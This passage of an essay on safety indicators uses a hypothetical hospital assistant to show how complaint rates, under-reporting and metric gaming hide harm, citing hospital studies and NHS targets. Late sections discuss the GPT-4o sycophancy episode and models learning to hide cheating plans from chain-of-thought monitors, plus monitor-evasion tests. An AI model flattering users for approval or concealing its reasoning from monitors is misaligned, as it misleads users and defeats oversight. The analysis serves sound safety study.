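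Other methods use Subjective Logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formulas. With r observations for a claim and s against it, belief is r/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). Twelve months without an alarm therefore give a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14.

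The method combines independent and dependent evidence by different rules. Cumulative fusion, the rule for independent sources, adds up the observations. If the hospital used it to combine six copies of its complaint record in support of one claim that the assistant is safe, twelve observations would count as 72, and uncertainty would fall from 0.14 to 0.03 without any new data. Averaging fusion, the rule for dependent sources, would leave uncertainty at 0.14. The analyst still has to recognise that the six records are the same and choose the right rule.

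That can be difficult when the overlap is partial. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), which studies networks of trust, observes that the literature has no well-defined notion of independent evidence. In its example, two opinions both depend on trust in one intermediary, so adding them together counts that trust twice. The hospital would make this mistake if it combined its harmful-advice and late-emergency indicators as if they were independent, because both depend on trust in the classifier.

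Separate evidence is not sufficient either. Herd and colleagues call two opinions independent when they draw on distinct bodies of information, and note that this differs from statistical independence. Two classifiers could read entirely different conversations and still miss the same errors because both are built on one supplier's language model, so their β could be high.

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) apply this logic to indicators in operation. Their example is a simulated car that must recognise traffic cones at roadworks. The monitor examines ten video frames at a time and records a violation for any frame in which the car misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Frames without violations gradually raise confidence in the claim about the detector, and a violation lowers it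 at once.

This rightly treats alarms as urgent, but it also raises confidence whenever there is no alarm, whatever the reason. In the published procedure, a frame that contains no cones counts as a success, although it gives no evidence of whether the detector can see one. The simulator also supplies the true number of cones, which a car on a real road would not have. If a fault made the monitor record no cones, every frame would count as a success, and after a thousand such frames the runtime evidence alone would give a belief of 0.998.

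The method allows one indicator to support several claims, and it assumes that successive groups of frames are independent. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues recommend separate subclaims for leading and lagging indicators, partly to avoid double counting. They leave correlated indicators and correlation over time to future work. An operator using the method today would have to trace each reading to its source by hand and count it only once for each claim. Even then, the formula has no term for the chance that the indicator was unable to detect a violation.

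## Why complaint rates and incident counts stay low when safety worsens

A complaint rate can miss violations even when it works as designed. A wrong dose adds to a hospital's complaint count only if no clinician or pharmacist corrects it first, the patient recognises the error and decides to complain, and staff record the complaint correctly. Some errors drop out at each step, so the count can hold steady while the number of errors grows.

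### Errors that a later safeguard catches

The self-steering aircraft in Denney and Pai's example has five safeguards between a fault and a runway overrun. Four, including the fallback, keep the aircraft close to the centreline. The fifth, emergency braking, stops it from running off the side of the runway when the others fail. If the centreline markings are obscured and the fallback doesn't work, braking will usually still prevent an overrun, so neither problem will appear in a count of overruns.

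A record of 1,000 taxi operations without an overrun is weak evidence that the safeguards still work. In these illustrative figures, the estimated probability of an overrun is about 1.6 per 100,000 operations when every safeguard works as designed, about 2.4 when the operator relaxes the fallback, and about 24 when the operator also relaxes braking. The chance of 1,000 operations without an overrun is 98% with every safeguard working and 79% with both relaxed, so such a record is only 1.25 times as likely in the safer state. A manager who thought the two states equally likely beforehand should give the safer one a probability of 56% after seeing that record.

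In the relaxed state, the operator would need about 12,500 operations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one overrun, while the indicator on the fallback crossed its threshold after ten operations.

However, most of the added risk comes from the braking, which an indicator on the fallback does not cover. Denney and Pai put the reliability of the relaxed braking at about 96%. If an overrun happens only when the aircraft strays from the centreline and the brakes then fail, the tenfold rise from 2.4 to 24 implies that braking used to work about 99.6% of the time. It now fails about once in every 25 emergencies instead of once in 250. But the earlier safeguards keep these emergencies rare, at about six in 1,000 operations by the same figures, so an operator who waits for the brakes to fail in service will wait for thousands of operations.

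A coarse scale can hide the change too, if a manager sees only the grade. Denney and Pai also grade the risk on a matrix with five levels of probability and five of severity. After the operator relaxed the fallback, the probability of the overrun rose by half, but its grade stayed "low".

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the same difficulty with road deaths. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 74 million miles, and robotaxi companies were then claiming one to three million miles each. Over three million miles, a fleet that matched human drivers would have a 96% chance of causing no deaths, and a fleet ten times as deadly would still have a 67% chance. Companies cannot simply add up miles across software upgrades to get a larger sample, because an upgrade may change how the car drives.

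Later safeguards also catch the hospital assistant's errors. Suppose it gives 90 wrong answers about medicines a month, and clinicians and pharmacists correct 99% of them before anyone takes a wrong dose. About one patient a month is harmed. A new language model then makes ten times as many errors, and about nine patients a month are harmed. Later, patients grow used to the assistant and stop asking clinicians, who then catch only half the errors, and the number harmed rises to 450. If one harmed patient in fifty complains, the hospital receives on average 0.02, then 0.2, then 9 complaints a month from this cause. Even 9 is smaller than the amount by which the monthly total varies by chance, which is about 10.

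### Harm that nobody recognises

Hospitals are a good place to check whether one harmed patient in fifty is too low a guess, because researchers can look for harm in patients' medical records and then see whether the hospital's own reporting systems captured it. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice.

The earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm. Physicians then reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 harmful events. The investigators asked each hospital whether its incident reporting systems contained the event and, if not, why. Hospitals answered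 for 293 events, and their systems had recorded 40 of them (14%).

Hospital administrators thought that in 62% of all events, staff had probably not seen anything to report. Sometimes no error was perceptible (12% of all events) or the harm was an expected side effect (also 12%). In other cases the harm was common, or the symptoms appeared after the patient had gone home. These staff were trained and could examine the patient and read the chart, while someone at home asking an assistant about their tablets has much less information.

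The 14% is also an average of very different rates. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at a definite moment and is easy to recognize, whereas an infection develops over days and can look like an ordinary complication. The hospital group therefore couldn't apply one capture rate to all six assumptions.

In this sample, staff reported two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. That is 11%, no better than the 14% rate for harm in general. The unreported cases included four patients who died of bleeding after receiving blood-thinning drugs. The numbers are small, and HHS OIG warns that hospitals may have failed to find or hand over some reports two years after the events, so the true capture rate may have been higher than 14%.

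### Harm that people recognise but do not report

Staff in the 2012 study did not report another 25% of events, though they commonly report events of those kinds. Administrators suspected that staff lacked time or assumed a colleague would report the event. Reporting all of these would have raised the capture rate only to 38%, so failure to recognise harm was the larger problem. But obvious harm can also go unreported. A September 2025 report listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay.

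The Inspector General repeated the hospital study with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harmful events, and hospitals replied about 266 of them. Hospitals had missed half of those 266, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025. They had definitely captured 94, or 35%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that investigators couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%.

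This figure is not comparable with the much lower 14%, because the newer study also counted harm found by surveillance systems other than incident reports. Hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%), according to Fierce Healthcare. Hospitals may have become better at looking for harm without staff becoming any more likely to report it. Severity again made no difference to the chance of capture.

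Unlike the two American studies, a Dutch study isolates complaints from patients, which the hospital assistant relies on. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) used a review of 5,375 patient records from 14 hospitals, in which physicians had found 498 adverse events. The researchers searched for each event in informal complaints, formal complaints, legal claims and staff incident reports, and found 18 of the 498, or 3.6%.

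Staff had reported ten of the events and patients or their relatives had reported nine, including one that both reported. The paper also gives the patients' figure as 14, but only nine fits the total of 18. Using nine, complaints and claims together captured 1.8% of the adverse events. Yet the hospitals had received 10,668 reports that year through the four channels.

The Dutch figure is an imperfect guide. The sample included as many patients who had died as patients who went home, and the researchers had to leave out anonymous reports, so they may have missed some matches. The data are also from 2004, and pressing a complaint button in a chat window takes less effort than writing to a committee. But later studies of voluntary reporting found similar gaps. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, searching records for warning signs, such as abnormal test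 results, detected harm from antifungal drugs about 37 times as often as the hospital's spontaneous reports did. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues in which voluntary reports captured about 4% of adverse events.

A rate of 2% is therefore a reasonable one to test the hospital's reasoning with, although nobody has measured it for an AI assistant.

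### What a month without complaints proves

Suppose the hospital receives no complaints about medicine advice in a month with a million conversations. If every wrong answer led to a complaint, this would be strong evidence that the error rate is low. At an error rate of p, the chance of no such complaints would be (1 − p)^1,000,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 per million. That is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, since any higher rate would make a month without these complaints less than 5% likely. The safety case allows 100 errors per million, so the assumption would look safe by a wide margin.

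If only a fraction r of errors leads to a complaint, the bound rises to 3/r per million. The table shows this bound for several of the capture rates above.

| Share of errors that lead to a complaint | Upper bound on errors per million conversations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 14%, as for US hospital staff in 2008 | 21 |
| 3.6%, as for all four Dutch channels together | 83 |
| 2% | 150 |
| 1.8%, as for Dutch patients and relatives | 166 |

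If patients report 2% of errors, the bound of 150 per million exceeds the assumed limit of 100 per million. The absence of complaints supports the assumption at the 95% level only if patients report at least 3% of errors, and one of the two Dutch figures is above 3% while the other is below it. So the conclusion depends almost entirely on the reporting rate, which the complaint record doesn't contain. Managers can estimate that rate by searching for unreported errors, but not by counting complaints more carefully.

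This is not evidence that the assumption is false. If the assistant made exactly 100 errors a month and patients reported 2% of them, the hospital would expect two complaints a month but would receive none in about 14% of months. Six silent months at the same reporting rate would lower the bound to 25 per million, as long as the supplier had not replaced the language model during that time. For errors that no patient can recognise, the reporting rate r is zero, and no number of silent months gives a bound.

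A low complaint rate can in principle still show that errors are increasing if the share of errors reported is steady, at least if the hospital counts complaints about medicines separately. If 2% of errors lead to complaints, a rise from 100 to 300 errors a month raises the expected number of complaints from two to six. An alarm threshold of six complaints would give few false alarms, because with two expected, six or more would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of months. But it would catch the tripled error rate in only about 55% of months.

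A larger problem is that reporting rates change. If patients learn that nobody answers complaints and half of them stop writing, errors can double while the number of complaints stays the same. When a hospital makes complaining easier, the count can rise without any increase in errors. In the 2012 study, ten of the 34 administrators HHS OIG interviewed said their data were sometimes hard to interpret, because more reports of an event might mean more events or only better reporting.

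Reports are still useful. Administrators in that study valued them because the people involved could describe what happened and what might have caused it, and 18 of the 34 said they combined reports with reviews of medical records. A detailed report of one wrong dose may help a hospital find a fault that has caused hundreds more, but the number of reports does not measure how often that fault occurs.

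Outside inspectors may not correct that mistake. The organisations that accredit American hospitals told the investigators that they look at how a hospital uses information about harmful events, but would not examine how it collects that information unless their survey turned up a problem. If the reporting system misses most harm, they may see little reason to examine it.

### Reports under the wrong heading

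A hospital can receive a report of harm and still not pass it on to the authorities that count such events. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, checked whether the 94 captured events from the second American study reached these authorities. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and the hospitals reported five. State authorities should have received reports of eight events but received one. The seven unreported events included two that contributed to a patient's death and two that caused permanent harm.

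Confusion about the rules probably explains part of this. One hospital did not report an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, because staff believed the patient had arrived with it. The reviewing physicians found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission, but it was missing from the count of infections the hospital had caused. A ward that assumed every patient had arrived with the infection could report no hospital-caused cases.

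Definitions of harm can exclude whole classes of events from incident counts. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events in the 2018 sample to be harm, and said that recording another 18% was not standard practice. HHS OIG found that hospitals often applied narrow definitions of harm, and recommended that federal agencies agree on a common classification.

Patients also write about what bothers them, which may not be what harmed them. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues found 83 reports about patients who had suffered an adverse event, but only 23 concerned the event itself. Their example is relatives who complain about how doctors communicate when the adverse event was a wrong dose. If a patient tells the hospital that the assistant "was confusing about my tablets", a clerk could reasonably file the complaint under ease of use. The complaint still adds to the overall total, but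 anyone who counts only safety complaints will miss it.

*A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents*, a later paper on hospital software, warns that incident reports may over-represent events that people perceive as unusual or serious. Most of the assistant's errors will not seem unusual or serious when they occur.

### Averages that hide a group of people

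Even if patients recognised and reported every error, a single rate might not show which patients were harmed. Koopman and Widen criticise the common view that automated vehicles are safe enough once they cause fewer deaths overall than human drivers. In one of their hypotheticals, total deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also cite the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that the public would accept a vehicle that saved 1,000 occupants but killed 100 more pedestrians, even though 900 fewer people would die overall.

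The hospital's fourth assumption, that Spanish answers are as accurate as English ones, is about this kind of difference. Suppose one conversation in ten is in Spanish and both languages start with 90 errors per million. Staff then add new guidance in English only. English errors fall to 50 per million and Spanish errors rise to 400. The overall rate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 400, or 85 per million, which is lower than before and within the limit of 100. Managers who looked only at the overall rate would report an improvement, although Spanish speakers now receive wrong answers eight times as often as English speakers.

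An average rate also changes when the mix of cases changes. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile differs by about a factor of five between the safest and most dangerous types of road. A company that moved its cars from rural highways to the turnpike would therefore improve its record without improving the cars. The hospital could unintentionally lower its complaint rate in the same way by letting the assistant send appointment reminders. It opens a review at 200 complaints per million conversations. If reminders added another million conversations that nobody complained about, complaints about everything else, including medicines and emergencies, could rise from 100 to almost 400 before anyone opened a review.

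An improvement in one part of a system can also hide a decline in another. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers. The whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and the computer driver is worse than a person driving the same car. They cite a real analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early users of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off. The cars were still said to be much safer than the average American vehicle.

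Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. The fair comparison is between the same car with and without the computer driver, which a fleet-wide average doesn't provide. The hospital would have the same problem if it hired more night nurses the same month its supplier switched to a weaker language model. Complaints about slow responses would fall, complaints about wrong answers would rise, and the total might not change.

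### Texas City and the injury rate

An average can also mix hazards that have little to do with one another. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers. The European Commission's *Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2019), a guide for inspectors of hazardous industrial sites, lists Texas City among the accidents after which companies were found to have conflated monitoring of personal safety with monitoring of process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and similar injuries to individual workers. Process safety means keeping flammable and toxic substances from leaking, burning or exploding.

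Companies usually measure personal safety by the frequency of injuries that cause lost working time. A low rate is a good sign about the hazards that injure people regularly, but it is almost no evidence about a hazard that has injured nobody yet. Suppose a refinery averages 20 such injuries a year, all from slips and falls, and the annual chance of an explosion that would injure 100 people rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The expected number of injuries per year rises from 20.01 to 21. In 99 years out of 100, there is no explosion and the recorded number stays around 20, typically varying by four or five either way, so even an accurate injury rate would give no warning of the increased risk.

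Process safety depends on assumptions of a different kind. From the Commission's examples of indicators, they include these:

- safety-critical equipment works when staff test it or the plant needs it
- staff carry out inspections on schedule
- operators receive training before a changed system starts up
- managers assess the risk before they postpone repairs to critical equipment

All four can be false on a day when nobody is hurt. One of the Commission's examples of a near miss involves a flare system, which burns off waste gas. A drum in the system fills too high with liquid while its level indicator is faulty, and an operator notices by eye before the liquid reaches the flare. Nobody loses a day's work, so the injury rate doesn't change, even though an instrument failed and only the operator's attention prevented something worse.

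The Commission argues against relying on injury rates because several major accidents happened at sites with exemplary personal safety records, and because little correlation has been proven between injury statistics and the control of major hazards. The accidents alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because many sites have good injury records and some of those sites will have accidents by chance. The lack of a proven correlation is stronger evidence, although major accidents are so rare that a real correlation would be hard to demonstrate.

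The European Commission still considers injury monitoring a necessary part of managing safety, since workers do slip and fall. It advises adding leading and lagging indicators for each critical risk control system and tying them to the major accidents described in the site's safety report.

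## How gaming one metric can silence several alarms

A refinery's injury rate can miss a growing danger of explosion even when nobody tampers with it. When bonuses or mandatory reviews depend on a metric, people also have a reason to lower it directly. Gaming here means changing a metric's value without changing the safety it is supposed to reflect. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in England's National Health Service (NHS), uses the word more broadly to include letting performance slip where no target applies.

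Gaming differs from error in its motive. A clerk who accidentally files a complaint under the wrong heading has made an error, but a manager who tells the clerk to use that heading because the total is too high is gaming the metric. The resulting records can be identical. Random errors should sometimes raise a count and sometimes lower it, but unintentional under-reporting only lowers it, so a one-sided pattern is weak evidence of gaming on its own. Auditors can sometimes distinguish gaming from error. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked waiting-list figures at 41 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. According to Bevan and Hood, it found reporting errors at 19 trusts and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

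Real improvement lowers a count because fewer things go wrong, but it can still mislead if it lasts only while the count is being taken. Surveys by the British Medical Association reported that hospitals commonly brought in extra staff while the government was measuring emergency department waits. Patients who came during that period presumably got faster care, but the figures were a poor guide to the rest of the year.

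### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with a more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines each.

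In regressional Goodhart, the metric and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so choosing the best score selects partly for luck. Suppose the hospital tries ten versions of the assistant's instructions for a month each and keeps the one with the fewest complaints. If all ten are equally safe and average 100 complaints a month with a standard deviation of 10, the chosen version will typically have had about 85. The next month, its count will return to about 100.

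In extremal Goodhart, optimizing for the metric pushes the system outside the range in which the metric and the goal were correlated. A slightly warmer tone may reduce complaints and also help anxious patients follow advice, but an assistant tuned to be as warm as possible may tell a patient with chest pain not to worry.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a metric and a goal are correlated but changing one doesn't change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. Selecting for length then produces longer answers of the same quality. At the hospital, a web designer who moves the complaint button into a menu to tidy the page reduces complaints without changing safety.

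Adversarial Goodhart is the only one of the four mechanisms that needs an agent who games the metric on purpose, such as a manager who hides the button because the complaint rate is too high. If investigators look for a culprit and find none, they have ruled out only this mechanism. They can't yet declare the metric sound, because any of the other three could still be distorting it.

The damage this pressure does depends partly on how far the metric can diverge from the goal. *On Goodhart's law* models a metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are more common than huge improvements, M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M. Something similar holds for a complaint rate. A drop from 100 complaints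 a month to 90 may well mean the month was slightly safer, but a drop to three probably means the complaint form is broken or hidden, because a form fault can easily remove 97% of complaints and a better assistant hardly could.

### Four ways to lower the complaint rate

Suppose a bad month at the hospital would normally bring 250 complaints from a million conversations, above the review threshold of 200. The table uses invented figures to show four ways to avoid a review.

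| Move | On the hospital assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make complaints harder to file | The form moves behind a login, and half the patients give up | 125 complaints per million conversations |
| Redefine an incident | A complaint no longer counts if the assistant apologises and the patient doesn't reply, which removes 80 | 170 per million conversations |
| Move the threshold | The review level rises from 200 to 300 | 250 per million conversations, but no review |
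| Change the denominator | The rate counts messages instead of conversations, at five messages to a conversation | 50 per million messages |

Each move in the table has a respectable explanation. A login keeps out spam and protects patient data, and a service that has just opened to new patients may need a higher threshold for a while. The timing is often better evidence than the explanation, especially if nobody proposed the change until the rate came near 200. Managers can also calculate the rate under both the old and new rules for a few months. This exposes every move except the login, which stops complaints from reaching the hospital.

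All four moves affect every assumption the metric monitors, including ones the manager wasn't trying to hide. A manager who raises the threshold to get through a winter of late nurses also makes it harder to detect a software update that shows patients each other's data, and may not know that the same metric monitors data privacy. With separate metrics, tampering with the one for nurses would not affect the privacy alarm.

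### When gaming pays

A simple calculation suggests that a shared metric is also more tempting to game. Let b be what a manager gains by silencing one alarm, c the downside of gaming one metric, including the risk of getting caught, and m the number of assumptions the metric checks. Gaming the metric is worthwhile for the manager when mb exceeds c.

With b = 1, c = 3 and m = 6, gaming the shared metric gives the manager a net gain of 6 − 3 = 3. Gaming one of six separate metrics gives 1 − 3 = −2, and gaming all six gives 6 − 18 = −12. Sharing changes the manager's decision whenever c is between b and mb, here between 1 and 6. If c is below 1, the manager would game the separate metrics too, and if c is above 6, gaming even the shared metric isn't worthwhile.

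The argument has four premises:

1. The gain grows in proportion to the number of assumptions behind the metric.
2. The cost of gaming a metric stays the same however many assumptions it backs.
3. Separate metrics bring separate gains and separate costs.
4. Managers act on the balance of gain and cost.

None of them is safe, starting with the gain. A manager has no reason to silence an alarm that would never have sounded. The hospital's complaint rate responds to at most two of its six assumptions, so gaming it would gain at most 2 at a cost of 3. If the hospital improved the metric until it responded to all six, gaming it would become worthwhile.

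Even then, a shared metric triggers only one review. If that review is the same burden for the manager whatever it uncovers, the gain from avoiding it is b, not mb. The chance that a review is due still grows with m. If each of six assumptions is independently false in 10% of months, at least one is false in 47% of months. If permanently changing the complaint form is a one-off burden of 3, the gains would make up for it in between six and seven months. For a metric that backs only one assumption, that would take 30 months. The temptation to game a shared metric therefore remains, but it builds up over time.

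The cost of gaming need not stay fixed either. A hospital with one metric instead of six could spend its whole auditing budget on that one. If six times the auditing makes gaming six times as costly, the manager compares 6b with 6c, which is the same as comparing b with c, so sharing the metric adds no temptation. The calculation therefore applies to organisations that choose a single metric to save money on checking.

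Even when each alarm has its own metric, gaming one metric can secure the whole gain. Suppose the manager loses a bonus worth 6 if any of six alarms sounds. In a month when only one alarm is due, gaming its metric costs 3 and saves 6, so it still pays. With the same 10% figure, about three quarters of the months in which any alarm is due have exactly one due. The six metrics discourage gaming only in the remaining quarter, when the manager would have to game two or more.

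One person may also be able to alter all six metrics in one database. If it costs 3 to get access and 0.1 to change each figure, gaming all six costs 3.6 and brings in 6. Giving the metrics different owners would raise that cost again.

Some managers don't calculate this way. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital trust, St George's, that twice drew attention to its own failures in heart and lung transplants and suspended the work before the government withdrew its status. They call people who report their own failures "saints". "Honest triers" don't volunteer their failures but don't fiddle the data either, while others game when they have a reason and an opportunity. Bevan and Hood also warn that honest managers may learn to game if they see gamers rewarded. The premise that managers follow the incentive could become more accurate the longer a target stays in force.

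### English ambulances and the eight-minute target

From 2001 the English health department published an annual rating of every NHS trust. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this as a process of naming and shaming that gave each trust zero to three stars and last published ratings in July 2005. The single score combined about 50 kinds of target, and managers of trusts that did badly risked losing their jobs. In the terms of the calculation above, many metrics determined one bonus.

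For ambulance trusts, one key target was to reach 75% of category A calls (immediately life-threatening emergencies) within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. It began to count towards trusts' star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

The Commission for Health Improvement, a government inspectorate, then examined how trusts had recorded their times and found evidence in a third of them that staff had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses falls unevenly from minute to minute. The suspicious records had a spike at eight minutes, which Bevan and Hood take as a strong sign that someone had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes.

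Altering times was only one way to reach 75%. The figure reflected good emergency care only if trusts also started the clock at the same moment, put the right patients in category A and served people wherever they lived, and a trust could improve its percentage by breaking any of these assumptions. The rules on when to start the clock were ambiguous. Trusts logged anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as category A. There were also strong allegations that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from rural areas to towns, where crews could reach more people in time.

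A trust can raise its response figure by reclassifying calls. Suppose it reaches 650 of 1,000 category A calls in time, or 65%. It then upgrades 1,000 less serious calls from streets near its depots to category A and reaches 850 of those in time. The combined figure is 1,500 out of 2,000, exactly 75%, but the original patients wait at least as long as before. These numbers are invented, and the wide variation in the share of calls that trusts put in category A may reflect a vague definition more than deliberate abuse. But inspectors did find that some patients in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious patients whose calls were labelled category A.

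The star ratings hid even more than the ambulance figure did. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care. At one major hospital, managers met the waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

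It is harder to say how much of the reported improvement was real. The inspectorate found altered times at only a third of ambulance trusts, so some of the rise was probably genuine. Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, argues that the targets brought real improvements in care. Wales, which published no star ratings, offers a rough comparison. By 2002, hospital waiting times had fallen in England but risen in Wales, according to a summary of Bevan's research by LSE, the London university where he worked. Those were also official figures, and nobody audited them systematically. For emergency departments, there was also a patient survey. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had been. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, but a 19-point gap still needs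 an explanation.

Bevan and Hood's remedies include proper audits of the data, random visits by inspectors, and keeping managers uncertain about exactly what the government will measure and when. They compare this uncertainty to that created by speed cameras, where drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. All of these remedies raise c in the calculation above.

### When training raises the metric

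An AI system can learn to improve a metric even if no manager intends to mislead anyone. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model write responses, score them with one or more reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If user approval is one of those signals, training will strengthen whatever behavior earns approval, whether or not it helps the user.

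In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

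Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, gave generally positive results. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had also used the ratings to help train the model, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well on the A/B test.

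Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag it, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive numbers, and went with the latter. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

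OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It committed to treating behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may be a better signal, but it still measures whether users are pleased.

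This is OpenAI's own account, and it can't isolate the effect of the ratings because the update combined several changes. The company monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days before it reversed the update, so the same kind of data that misled it before release may have helped it afterwards.

The hospital could repeat the episode by letting its supplier train the assistant on patients' ratings. A patient who wants to double a dose would rather hear "that should be fine" than be told to ring the clinic. A parent prefers a diagnosis to a refusal, and a frightened patient may welcome being told it isn't an emergency. As the assistant learns to give these answers, its medicine advice gets worse, fewer patients consult a clinician, it diagnoses children, and some emergencies never reach a nurse. Complaints fall throughout, without anyone at the hospital or the supplier acting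 dishonestly.

### Keeping a safety signal out of the reward

One defence is to withhold the safety signal from training, so that the system isn't rewarded for changing it. AI developers try to do this with a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a stated plan to cheat on a task. If training rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, a model could learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 therefore recommend withholding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its work during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

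The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that it graded chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability (a monitor's ability to predict the model's behavior), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed in its outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. A limited lapse may therefore do little visible damage, although OpenAI expects enough pressure of this kind to reduce monitorability.

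Separating a model's reasoning from its graders removes one cause of declining monitorability but leaves others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is less monitorable than its predecessor's, and that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company judged Astra better aligned overall. The overview gives no cause for the decline, so we can't tell from this case how well separation works. A model's design may also matter. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Hiding the reasoning from graders would not prevent that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*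 (2026) reports that the company now evaluates monitorability itself, both during training and before deployment, which is useful because separation can't prevent every decline.

People can also reintroduce the pressure by using test results to choose between models. Suppose the hospital's supplier keeps a safety test out of training but uses it to decide which version to release. The test wrongly passes an unsafe version 5% of the time. If the supplier trains 20 unsafe versions, tests each one and releases the first to pass, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the test's mistakes are independent. Even though the test wasn't used in training, the supplier's choice favoured a version whose problems the test missed.

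The harder problem for the hospital is that two signals can measure nearly the same thing. Even if the supplier trains on thumbs-up ratings and never sees a complaint, training still lowers the complaint rate, because patients who are pleased with an answer seldom complain about it. Having pharmacists review a random sample of answers would be a more reliable check, since a pharmacist can mark an answer wrong even if the patient liked it.

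That protection has a drawback, because the supplier will want to use the pharmacists' corrections to improve the assistant. It could train the assistant on half of the reviewed answers and keep the other half for checking. The supplier could use the second half to tell whether the assistant had only memorised the corrections, but not whether it had learned to write errors that pharmacists tend to overlook.

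## What defence in depth requires, applied to indicators

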